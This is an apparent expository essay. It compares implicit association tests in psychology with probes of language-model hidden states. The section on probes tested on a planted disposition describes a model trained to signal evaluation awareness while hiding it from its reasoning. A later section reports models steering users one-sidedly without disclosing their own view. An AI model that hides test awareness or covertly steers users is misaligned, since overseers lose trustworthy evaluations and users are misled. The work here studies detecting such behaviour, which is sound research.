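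Self-reports did worse on socially sensitive topics, as the editing argument predicts. In the 32 samples on behavior between Black and White people, the average correlation with behavior was 0.236 for the IAT and 0.117 for self-reports. But both measures predicted outcomes better when they agreed more closely with each other, which fits the argument less well. The IAT therefore tended to work best where self-reports also worked better and psychologists had less need of it.

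In 2013 Oswald and colleagues pooled older and newer studies of behavior toward stigmatized groups. They found an average correlation of only 0.148 between behavior and scores on implicit association tests (IATs) about Black and White people, and concluded that the test "provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom".

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, attributed most of the difference to which correlations each team included. The 2009 team included a correlation only if theory or the study's researchers gave a reason to expect it. Oswald and colleagues included any correlation with an outcome that arguably measured discrimination. One study, for example, asked people to judge a Black person's athletic and academic abilities. An IAT on racial stereotypes about those abilities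 should predict the judgments, so both teams included that correlation. There is less reason to expect an IAT that pairs Black and White faces with good and bad words to predict them, and only Oswald and colleagues included that correlation.

| Correlations | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|
| In both meta-analyses in the same form | 100 | 0.259 |
| In the 2013 meta-analysis but not the 2009 one | 103 | 0.096 |
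| In the 2013 meta-analysis but excluded by the 2009 rules | 52 | 0.025 |
| Race correlations from 2013 that meet the 2009 rules | 131 | 0.204 |

The reply accounts for most of the disagreement, but the 2009 rules have a weakness, because it is easier to find a reason for expecting a correlation after seeing that it is large. Oswald and colleagues also included 33 correlations between race IATs and behavior toward White people alone, which averaged about zero. The original articles had left out 20 of these. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge that there was no strong theoretical reason to expect no correlation here, because a race IAT depends as much on associations with White people as on associations with Black people. If Anna's score came from warm feelings about White people, we might expect her to be especially nice to them. Greenwald and colleagues consider both sets of rules justifiable.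 The average correlation is about 0.20 in studies where researchers had a particular link in mind, and 0.15 is closer to what we would expect without one.

Kurdi and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis in 2019 and found that how well the IAT predicted behavior depended heavily on a study's design. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 for the worst-matched designs to 0.37 for the best-matched. An IAT compares two groups, so it predicts an outcome better if the outcome also compares them, such as how much friendlier a manager is to White applicants than to Black ones. Few studies were at either extreme, and the researchers used the same studies to identify the helpful features and to calculate the averages, so new studies with those features might give a correlation below 0.37. Still, the range shows that a single average for "the IAT" can be misleading.

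How much the correlation varies between situations also affects estimates of how much of people's behavior the test explains. The usual measure, the share of variance explained, is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.148 explains 2.2% of the differences between people. Greenwald and colleagues argue that the right figure for the 2013 data is 4.4%, because the true correlation varies between situations. For example, if the correlation is 0.30 in half of the situations and 0 in the rest, the average is 0.15 and its square is 2.25%, but the average of the two squares is 4.5%. The higher figure applies to someone who knows which kind of situation they are in, and the lower one to someone who uses the same prediction rule everywhere.

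### What an implicit score adds

Psychologists usually also have self-reports from a questionnaire, so they need to know how much adding the IAT improves a prediction based on those. This improvement, called incremental validity, can be far smaller than the IAT's predictive power on its own.

Suppose implicit scores correlate with some behavior at 0.25, self-reports correlate with it at 0.40, and the two measures correlate with each other at 0.40. The implicit scores alone explain 0.25², or about 6% of the variance in behavior, and the self-reports alone explain 16%. But implicit scores would correlate with the behavior at 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 merely because they overlap with self-reports. Only the remaining 0.09 is new, and the share of variance it adds is

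(0.25 − 0.16)² ÷ (1 − 0.40²) = 0.0081 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.01

So the implicit score adds about 1%, and the two measures together explain 17%.

Even this 1% does not show that people have a separate implicit attitude. Suppose everyone has just one attitude, which correlates with the behavior at 0.50, with the questionnaire at 0.80 and with the implicit test at 0.50. If the measurement errors are unrelated, the questionnaire will correlate with behavior at 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, the implicit test with behavior at 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, and the two measures with each other at 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. These are the same three correlations as before. The implicit test improves the prediction only because the questionnaire missed part of the attitude. A second questionnaire as good as the first would have added 3.5%.

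Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023), in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, warn that this mistake is especially likely in large samples with moderately reliable measures, which are common in this research. Their remedy is a structural equation model, in which researchers split each measure into several parts, estimate what the parts share and treat the rest as noise. Researchers can then test whether the shared part of the implicit measure predicts anything that the shared part of the self-report does not.

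### Four tests and 250 outcomes

Axt, Buttrick and Feng applied this method to data from 120,882 volunteers on the Project Implicit website. Each session covered one of ten topics, such as race, age or weight, and included one of four implicit measures, a short self-report and 25 questions that served as outcomes. Two of the implicit measures were the IAT and evaluative priming. The third was a single-category IAT, in which people sort good and bad words along with faces from only one group. The fourth was the sorting paired features task, in which people see a face and a word together and choose among four combinations, such as "Black and good".

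| Measure | Average correlation with outcomes | Outcomes predicted | Outcomes predicted beyond self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-category IAT | 0.098 | 76% | 64% |
| IAT | 0.079 | 60% | 35% |
| Sorting paired features | 0.062 | 50% | 23% |
| Evaluative priming | 0.028 | 24% | 8% |

The percentages look more impressive than the correlations because every analysis included more than a thousand people, enough to make even a weak relation statistically detectable. A correlation of 0.098 explains about 1% of the variance. The IAT's average correlation also varied widely between topics. It was 0.21 for attitudes to gay and straight people, 0.12 for race and 0.01 for associations between gender and science.

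The single-category IAT wasn't clearly more reliable than the ordinary one. It seems to predict better because its content matches the outcomes, 78% of which concerned only the stigmatized group, such as views on whether companies may make older employees retire. Axt, Buttrick and Feng rescored the ordinary IAT using only the trials that showed stigmatized groups. This discarded three-quarters of the data, yet the share of outcomes the test predicted beyond self-report rose from about a third to 52%. Associations with the other group had apparently weakened the test's predictions. Axt, Buttrick and Feng advise researchers to fit the test to the outcome, rather than choose outcomes that suit the IAT, as Kurdi and colleagues had advised.

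A test that predicts better doesn't necessarily show more clearly how prejudiced people are. The average race IAT score was 0.35, in favor of White people. On the single-category version, which predicted outcomes at least as well, volunteers on average associated Black people more with good words than with bad ones. The zero point of such a test is hard to interpret, but these results are a reason not to treat a positive D score as proof of ill will just because D scores predict something.

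All 250 outcomes were self-reports, such as support for a policy or past contact with a group. Axt, Buttrick and Feng point out that this may have put implicit measures at a disadvantage, because these measures might be better at predicting automatic behavior, such as body language.

### The adversarial collaboration

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports an adversarial collaboration on the race IAT and similar tests. Researchers who disagreed ran the study together, so that neither side could blame the result on the other's methods. The 13 collaborators included Eric Uhlmann, who had worked on the 2009 meta-analysis, and Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had worked on the critical one in 2013.

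The study tested 2,114 White Americans on four implicit measures: the IAT, the single-category IAT, evaluative priming and the affect misattribution procedure, in which people rate unfamiliar Chinese characters. Participants also reported their racial attitudes and completed laboratory tasks designed to reveal discrimination, including one about trusting a partner with money. The researchers used structural equation models to allow for measurement error, and they repeated the analysis with many defensible methods to check that the result didn't depend on any one of them.

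The implicit measures correlated modestly with discrimination and explained about 2.5% of its variance beyond what self-reports explained. Self-reports explained about 45%, even though the measures of discrimination had weak internal reliability, which lowers correlations between raw scores.

The 45% refers to an estimated tendency underlying the behavioral tasks, after the models have removed noise, so a questionnaire would predict what someone does in a single task much less well. The same applies to the implicit measures. The raw correlations between the race IAT and the four behavioral measures ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

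Axt and colleagues also found some evidence that implicit measures predict behavior better for people with relatively low executive function (the ability to control one's attention and impulses) and for people with little motivation to control prejudice. The MODE model predicts both results, because someone who can't or doesn't want to override a first reaction should be more likely to act on it. The results fit less well with the hope that implicit tests would expose people who hide their prejudice, because people with little motivation to control prejudice have the least reason to edit their answers on a questionnaire.

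According to Axt and colleagues, the findings can be read optimistically or pessimistically. The optimistic reading is that implicit measures passed a demanding test, since they predicted discrimination in a large sample, beyond what people reported about themselves, in a study that some of the IAT's critics had helped design. The pessimistic reading is that the 2.5% they explained is very little after three decades of research, and that asking people directly explained about 18 times as much.

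The pessimistic interpretation better answers whether to believe Anna's D score or her questionnaire. Self-reports could hardly explain 45% of the variance in discrimination if they were mostly false answers given out of politeness. This doesn't rule out a small automatic influence that people fail to report. A decision about money also leaves time to think, which may favor self-reports, and a study of eye contact or tone of voice could have different results.

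The collaborators agree that the next step is to study organizations that hold people accountable for their decisions. A manager who has to justify every hire has more reason than a laboratory participant to override a first reaction, so under the MODE model, implicit attitudes should matter even less there.

### Do two IATs count as two measures?

Schimmack objected to an earlier version of this study in Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* The study's model estimates an "implicit attitude" from what the four implicit measures have in common. Evaluative priming and the affect misattribution procedure contributed little, correlating with the estimated attitude at about 0.08 and 0.25. The estimate therefore depended mostly on the two IATs, which are nearly the same task. The model assumed that the two were related only because both measure the attitude, and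 did not account for method variance, such as differences in skill at this kind of sorting.

Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) compares this to leaving two thermometers in the sun and a third in the shade. The first two agree closely because the sun heats both, so their agreement doesn't show that they measure the air temperature better than the third.

Caution may be one source of such overlap. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, describes an analysis of more than 100,000 test sessions on 39 topics. It found that differences in how much people slowed down to avoid mistakes affected IAT scores more than differences in their automatic associations did. A careful person would probably slow down on both IATs, but caution should matter less when people rate a Chinese character, since no rating is a mistake.

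A better measure of racial attitudes should predict discrimination better, but the race IAT did slightly worse than the affect misattribution procedure on three of four behavioral measures. The race IAT's correlations with the four measures were 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11, and those of the affect misattribution procedure were 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12. Schimmack therefore fitted a model that treated the two tests as equally valid. The estimated correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes rose from 0.41 in the original model to about 0.74. A model with only one attitude also fitted the data well once it allowed for overlap between similar tasks.

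The comparison with behavior is a good reason to doubt that the IATs measure the attitude especially well, but it is weaker evidence that implicit and explicit attitudes are the same. The 0.74 figure also assumes that the two measures are equally valid, and its margin of error (0.56 to 0.92) excludes a perfect correlation. The data are insufficient to estimate the overlap between the IATs within the original model, so both sides had to make an assumption about it.

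Schimmack's objection makes the 2.5% less certain than the broader finding that self-reports predicted discrimination much better. Method variance unrelated to race would make implicit attitudes look less connected with discrimination than they are. Removing it might raise their total correlation with behavior, but it would also bring them closer to self-reports, so they could add less to what self-reports already predict.

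Even psychologists who want to improve implicit measures accept that these measures add little to self-reports in predicting behavior. *Increasing the Validity of Implicit Measures* (2024) offers four possible reasons. The tests pick up processes that have nothing to do with attitudes. They measure what people like rather than what they want, and a smoker can want a cigarette without liking it. They measure associations rather than beliefs. They measure general attitudes, while behavior depends on the situation, so a man who dislikes dogs may be fond of his neighbor's dog. Each reason suggests a way to build a better test, and the chapter describes several attempts, but none makes the scores from existing IATs more predictive.

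### Small effects on many people

Greenwald and colleagues also defend the IAT by arguing that a weak correlation can matter a lot if it affects many people. They imagine that a large city's police officers have taken a race IAT, and that their scores correlate at 0.148 with how much more often they stop Black people than White people. In 76 New York precincts, police had stopped on average 38.2% more of the Black population than of the White population, with a standard deviation of 38.4%. From these figures, Greenwald and colleagues calculated that the difference would shrink by 9,976 stops a year if every officer scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above it. With a correlation of 0.236, it would shrink by 15,908.

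Ten thousand stops are a lot, which is a good reason not to dismiss a correlation of 0.15 just because it explains 2% of the variance. But the calculation compares two extreme police forces, and even between those two, the expected difference in stops would fall only from about 44% to 33%, leaving three-quarters of it. The standard deviation also comes from precincts, which differ in many ways besides their officers. Most importantly, lowering scores would reduce stops only if the associations cause them, and a correlation can't establish that.

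Greenwald and colleagues also mention a trial in which aspirin reduced the share of male doctors who had heart attacks from 2.16% to 1.27%, a correlation of only 0.035. A treatment can therefore save lives even when its effect is a small correlation. But the researchers in that trial assigned aspirin at random, so they knew it had caused the difference. People's implicit attitudes aren't assigned at random, so separate experiments are needed to test whether changing IAT scores changes behavior.

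Two of their other examples concern a different correlation, between people's group and their success. Under a rule that American courts use, an employer may be discriminating illegally if one group succeeds less than 80% as often as another. If the groups are the same size and half of all applicants succeed, the 80% threshold corresponds to a correlation of 0.111, which is lower than the IAT's average correlation with discrimination. Small disadvantages can also accumulate. If White employees have a 99% chance of passing each evaluation and Black employees have a 98% chance, 78% of the White employees and 60% of the Black employees will pass 25 in a row.

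These examples show how much harm discrimination can do, whereas the IAT's correlation with behavior measures how well the test distinguishes people who discriminate more from people who discriminate less. If every manager in a company favored White applicants to the same extent, no test could predict who discriminates more, and the IAT's correlation would be zero even if the discrimination were severe. Conversely, IAT scores can correlate with behavior in a group that doesn't discriminate against Black people overall. In *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*, Blanton and colleagues reanalyzed two influential early studies. Others had cited one of these studies as evidence that the IAT predicts discrimination against Black people, but its participants' behavior fitted a bias in favor of Black people. In both studies, IAT scores reduced prediction errors only slightly.

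### Predicting what one person will do

The argument about small effects doesn't apply to individuals, and Greenwald and colleagues don't claim that it does. They warn that the IAT's modest retest reliability and weak correlations with behavior make it risky to use for identifying people who are likely to discriminate, because it would misclassify too many people.

If IAT scores and discrimination both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.148, about 55 of every 100 people with above-average IAT scores will discriminate more than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.236, the number rises to about 58. Anna's D score is therefore almost useless for judging whether she treats Black people worse than most people do.

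Averages are more informative, as they were for US states. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, agree with their critics that implicit bias correlates better with outcomes when researchers combine many people's scores. A police department could reasonably use average scores to study differences between large precincts, but it would be wrong about nearly half of its officers if it used individual scores to decide which ones to keep off patrol.

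## Do internal readouts predict what models do, beyond what their answers show?

Questionnaires predict discrimination much better than association tests do, and the tests add little to predictions from the questionnaires. To make the same comparison for a language model, researchers must measure how much a probe improves on predictions from the model's answers. They first need a behavior to predict, which is harder to find for a model than for a person.

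### Behavior apart from the answer

Anna's questionnaire answer is separate from her later behavior. After she ticks "equally", researchers can watch her interview applicants the following week and see whether her implicit or explicit score better predicted how she treats them. When a model answers the mother with "it depends", that answer is already its advice, and the model may never do anything else for her. If researchers also use that answer as the behavior to be predicted, a probe can't improve the prediction, because the answer already matches it perfectly.

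Researchers therefore look for behavior that is separate from the answer, such as the choices a model makes in a later task. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then carried them out. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. Researchers can also remove a pressure on the answer and ask again, much as the bogus pipeline removed people's reason to be polite. Or they can train a disposition into a model, so that they know it is there before they test a probe.

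Probes are easier to test on factual questions because researchers can check them against an answer key, as Gekhman and colleagues did. Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers can show that a moral probe improves on the model's verdict only if the probe predicts something else the model does.

That behavior also depends on how researchers ask for it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models' stated preferences with their choices, let models reply "Equal" or "Depends" to moral dilemmas instead of forcing them to pick one of two actions. It left those replies out when ranking each model's preferences and reported their frequency separately. If a model replied "Depends" to half the dilemmas, its ranking would be based only on the other half.

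A probe can predict a model's behavior accurately without adding anything to what the model's answers already show. Only cases where the probe and the answers disagree can show that one is a better guide than the other. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 stories, and the model later acts as both predict in 80 of those. In the ten stories where they disagree, it acts as the probe predicts five times and as the answer predicts five times. The probe and the answers are then each right in 85 cases, and someone who already had the answers would make no more correct predictions by consulting the probe.

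### Word embeddings and biased software

Researchers ran into this problem before chatbots were common, with word embeddings. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the IAT into the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). To test for an association between men and careers, it first computes a score for each career or family word:

s = average cosine with male words − average cosine with female words

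It then compares the two sets of words:

effect size = (average s of career words − average s of family words) ÷ standard deviation of s across both sets

The effect size, like D, is a difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. If career words average 0.06, family words average −0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.08, the effect size is 1.25.

Caliskan and colleagues used the test to show that embeddings contain associations like those the IAT finds in people. Other researchers then used it to check whether they had made embeddings less biased, assuming that software built on those embeddings would become fairer too. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested that assumption on software that works out whom a pronoun refers to and software that detects hate speech in English or Spanish.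 The pronoun software is biased if it does better when "he" refers to a physician and "she" to a secretary than the other way around. A hate speech detector is biased if, for example, it misses more abuse aimed at women than at men.

To create embeddings with many different levels of bias, the researchers removed sentences from the training text that either fit stereotypes or went against them. They also took finished embeddings and moved words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. They then trained the software on each version and compared the software's bias with the embedding's WEAT score. They did this for two embedding methods, word2vec and fastText, and trained hundreds of models in all.

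No relationship held across all these conditions. With word2vec, WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with bias in the pronoun software, but with fastText they had none. For English hate speech, one measure of bias was the share of abuse against men that the detector caught minus the share of abuse against women that it caught. WEAT scores correlated positively with this difference under one way of altering the embeddings and negatively under the other. In Spanish, WEAT scores did not correlate positively with bias against women in any condition.

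Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two measures had covered different topics. One standard WEAT compares words for math and the arts, while the pronoun sentences are about jobs. Katô and Miyao repeated the study in English with 45 embeddings, taking new WEAT word sets from the data used to test the software.

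| Software and type of bias | Correlation with standard word sets | Correlation with matched word sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The striking reversal in the first row resembles what Kurdi and colleagues found for the IAT, which predicts behavior better when the test and the behavior match. But Katô and Miyao also used the matched word sets to choose which words to move around when creating the different levels of bias. This altered the associations that the pronoun software relies on, which makes a high correlation more likely than it would be among embeddings that differ for other reasons.

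Matching didn't help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't by itself make a tweet hate speech, so the detector has to use much more than single-word associations. This is discouraging for moral probes, since a model's behavior in a long task presumably also depends on much more than one association. Katô and Miyao caution that their results don't carry over directly to large language models.

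### Associations and decisions in newer models

The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews studies that found weak correlations between internal bias scores and biased behavior in models trained further for a task. It also cites studies that found stronger correlations when models received their task in a prompt or wrote summaries. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) concludes from similar research that internal scores are not enough to understand how bias will appear in a model's output.

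*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. It measured associations from forced answers rather than hidden states, by having each model divide 100 points per surname among outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. The models gave elite surnames more high-status points than common ones, from 6 more for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 more for Gemini 3.6 Flash. They also gave elite surnames more than equally rare surnames with no such reputation, so they weren't just reacting to rarity.

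The models then scored 192 invented people for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared several times with only the name changed. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference in scores between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were less certain, but none showed a large advantage for elite names. The correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20 across the eight models, which are far too few for a precise estimate. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07.

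Correlations this low are to be expected, because almost none of the models favored elite names and so there was little favoritism to predict. Each profile also included four kinds of relevant evidence, which gave the surname less chance to matter. Associations did predict GPT-4's decisions in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, but the model had just written those associations in the same prompt. The surname study is a better guide to whether a model that has learned a stereotype will use it when it has more relevant information.

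### Another model's hidden states as the baseline

Even if a probe improves on the model's answer, it may be using information that isn't specific to that model. Suppose a probe on Qwen's hidden states predicts which trivia questions Qwen will get right. Some questions are hard for every model, and Llama's hidden states represent the question as Qwen's do, so a probe on Llama's might predict Qwen's mistakes just as well. To claim privileged access, meaning that Qwen's hidden states contain something an outsider couldn't work out from the question, researchers have to show that a probe on Qwen's hidden states predicts Qwen's mistakes better than a probe on Llama's. Rahmani Azad and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared people's predictions of their own IAT scores with other people's predictions.

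Another model is a demanding baseline because models' hidden states resemble one another. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar eight models' hidden states were for every pair among 5,000 nouns. The researchers also had each model repeatedly pick the two words most related to a noun from a list of 16. A model's hidden-state similarities correlated at 0.74 with the average of the other models' and at only 0.43 with the pattern in its own choices. When the researchers predicted a model's hidden-state similarities from the other models and two older language systems, adding its own choices explained only about 2% more of the variance.

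In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states predict the correctness of its answers better than other models' hidden states do. They used three models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of math problems. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had answered. To predict whether Qwen would be right, the researchers trained one probe on Qwen's hidden states and others on those of Llama, Gemma and a model that only produces embeddings. The labels for every probe recorded whether Qwen's answers were correct.

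On the full sets of questions, a model's own hidden states did not reliably predict its answers better than other models' hidden states did. Gemma's hidden states predicted Gemma's factual answers slightly better than the others did, but they were usually also the best of any outside model's at predicting the other two models' answers, so they may just represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues saw that this comparison could hide privileged information. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math problems, so any signal in Llama's hidden states that predicts Llama's success will usually predict Qwen's as well. The researchers therefore kept the probes trained on all the questions but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

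On those questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its factual answers better than outside probes did in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe's AUC and a perfect score. For example, if the best outside probe had an AUC of 0.60, the model's own hidden states would reach about 0.62. In math, they had no advantage, and on one of the two math sets the outside probes did better in most layers.

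The researchers' explanation is that a model's recall of facts depends on what it happened to retain from training, while the difficulty of a math problem lies mostly in the problem itself. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states had no advantage in the earliest layers, but one appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model and then grew. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, showed the same contrast between facts and math, although it had no advantage on one of the sets of factual questions.

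The factual result is good evidence that some privileged information exists, but there isn't much of it. With the larger Qwen included in the comparison, Gemma's own hidden states improved on the best outside probe for trivia by 0.034, or 6.8% of the remaining distance. These figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 for Gemma's own states and 0.50 for the outside probe, averaged over layers. At the best layers, the improvement was 0.081. The test also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. A probe that relies on signs that Llama will succeed will make wrong predictions on questions where Qwen succeeds only when Llama fails. The 5% therefore probably overstates how much a model's own hidden states help with ordinary questions.

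Moral questions may not be like trivia in this respect. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may well represent a moral case, such as a secret search of a teenager's phone, in similar ways. If a probe on Llama's hidden states predicted how Qwen would act in such cases as well as a probe on Qwen's own hidden states did, the probes' scores would be evidence about the story and would give researchers no reason to think that Qwen was withholding anything.

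### Probes tested on a planted disposition

A model's awareness of being tested is hard to verify, because asking about it changes the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, the model identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for the previous version. But it mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A developer who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

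Donnelly and colleagues built a model whose awareness of being evaluated they could check. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose models put the sign § in their replies whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluation or the sign in its reasoning, while still putting the sign in its replies. Researchers can use the sign as a label for each reply and score a probe against it.

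The label seems reasonably good. When told in the prompt that it was not being evaluated, the model used the sign in less than 1% of replies on every set of questions in that check. When told that it was being evaluated, its use of the sign on one set of harmful requests rose from 5% to 94%. Without such instructions, it used the sign mostly for exam-style questions, which the original model also tended to identify as test questions. It didn't use the sign more often where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions, so the label covers awareness of exam questions better than awareness of that kind of test.

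Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes, all fitted to the original model so that they couldn't learn what the sign meant. They also tried two newer methods. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words a hidden state will make more likely later, and an Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each method just before the model began to reason.

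| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with ordinary users | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| A set of reasoning puzzles | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench, a test of evaluation awareness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Prompts meant to trigger awareness | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These figures overstate how well the methods work, because each is the best of at least ten versions. The puzzles were also too easy a test, because their prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. On the two sets designed to study awareness, the best probe performed at about chance. Four of the ten probes came from contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that don't, the method whose results Noël found to depend heavily on wording. The medians for these four probes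 ranged from 0.45 to 0.56.

The probes may have done badly partly because the extra training changed how the model represents tests, and a probe fitted to the retrained model might have done better. The study also covers only one model. But researchers who want to detect unspoken awareness in a new model similarly have to build a probe without knowing which replies involved awareness. Without the sign to check against, Donnelly and colleagues could not have told from the ten probes alone which ones worked.

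### Forecasting choices and advice

Few researchers have tested whether a moral probe predicts what a model will later choose. Studies more often test whether the probe can identify something in a text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trained six probes to tell sentences about a moral concern from matched neutral ones. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how much each of five ethical frameworks figures in a model's reasoning at each of four steps. A probe could do both tasks well and still fail to predict whether the model would help the mother install spyware.

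Hidden states can affect a model's choice without leaving any trace in the text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers altered a model's hidden states to attach a positive or negative pattern to one of two meaningless "zones", then stopped altering them and let the model choose a zone. The pattern affected the choice even when every visible word was the same. Because the researchers added the pattern themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often such patterns arise on their own.

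The best predictions so far concern preferences between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered two models pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model chose to complete. They used these choices to calculate a score for each task, then trained a probe to predict that score from the hidden state at the end of the task's prompt. For new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. For topics left out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

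Some tasks may be popular with any model, so Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on a separate model's representations of the task text. This probe predicted Gemma's choices less well than the original one. They then told Gemma to play an evil character, whose preferences correlated at −0.15 with Gemma's usual ones. When they applied the original probe to the hidden states of the evil character, its predictions correlated with the character's preferences at 0.24. This correlation is weak but positive, whereas a probe that had only learned which tasks Gemma usually likes would have produced a negative one.

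This is good evidence that a probe can predict a model's choices, partly from information specific to that model. To show incremental validity, researchers would also have to ask the model how much it would like each task and test whether the probe improved on predictions from those answers alone. The probe was also trained on the same kind of choices it had to predict. A moral probe trained on labeled sentences would have to generalize from the model reading about an act to the model choosing one, which is much harder.

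Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, come closest to testing this for moral and political questions. They gave six models 220 contested questions, including 50 moral dilemmas such as whether to report fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. They first forced each model to pick a side. In new conversations, a user then mentioned leaning toward one side and asked for help thinking it through. The forced choice provides the second kind of criterion, an answer given without pressure to agree with a user.

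On public policy, Ministral 14B went along with the user almost every time. A probe on its hidden states could still identify which side the model had picked when forced to choose. The probe was 88% accurate, compared with a baseline of 53%. The model's answers to users revealed almost nothing about that choice, so the probe added a great deal of information. Probes trained on one subject also worked on others, which makes it less likely that they had only learned which policies models tend to favor.

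But the probe predicted another answer. A researcher can find out which side Ministral picks without a user's influence by asking it to pick one. As for what Ministral will tell the next user about student debt, the way that user leans predicts the advice almost perfectly, and the probe adds hardly anything.

The side a model picks is more informative about its later advice on moral dilemmas, where all six models pushed their own side more than four times as hard as on public policy. Across all subjects, 46% of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly when the model had picked the other side, compared with 16% when it had picked the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't mention having a view. Pradhan and colleagues could predict this tendency from an ordinary forced-choice answer, without using hidden states.

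The forced choice also revealed a difference between two models. Muse Glimmer 30B and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies on public policy, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%. A model that answers "It depends" may therefore still pick a side firmly if pressed, and a second question is enough to find out. A probe is more useful when nobody can ask that question, for example when a developer is monitoring a live conversation.

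## Can a gap arise from the format of the two measurements?

Muse Glimmer 30B's noncommittal replies and its firm forced choices were both text answers, so they differed because of how the researchers asked. Anna's two tests also differ in format. She answers questions about whole groups in the questionnaire, while in the IAT she is timed as she sorts single faces and words. This difference in format alone might make her two scores disagree, even if she has only one attitude and reports it honestly.

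Memory researchers had this problem earlier, according to Payne and colleagues. The researchers compared tests on which people deliberately recalled words with tests on which previously seen words influenced people's answers without their trying to remember. The tests differed in so many ways that nobody could say what a difference in results meant. In 1989 Schacter, Bowers and Booker proposed giving everyone the same word fragments and changing only the instructions. People would be told to complete the fragments either with words they remembered studying or with the first words that came to mind.

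Payne and colleagues wanted to do the same for attitudes. Reaction-time tests don't allow it, because researchers can't turn a response time into a rating without changing the task. The affect misattribution procedure does, because its score is already based on ratings.

### One task, two instructions

In the usual, indirect version of this task, participants see a Black or White man's face and then a Chinese character, each for a tenth of a second. They rate the character on a four-point scale from very unpleasant to very pleasant. The instructions warn them that the faces can influence their ratings and ask them not to let this happen. If they still rate characters as more pleasant after White faces than after Black faces, the faces have influenced them against their intentions.

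In the direct version, participants see the same sequence but rate the face and try to ignore the character. The score in both versions is the average rating after White faces minus the average rating after Black faces. Apart from the number of trials, the versions differ only in whether people intend to express a feeling about the faces.

In Study 1, 75 students completed both versions and two questionnaires, the Modern Racism Scale and the Attitudes Toward Blacks Scale. The questionnaires include questions such as whether racial integration has benefited everyone.

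| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The two questionnaires | 0.68 |
| Direct and indirect ratings | 0.64 |
| Direct ratings and either questionnaire | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| Indirect ratings and either questionnaire | 0.24 to 0.25 |

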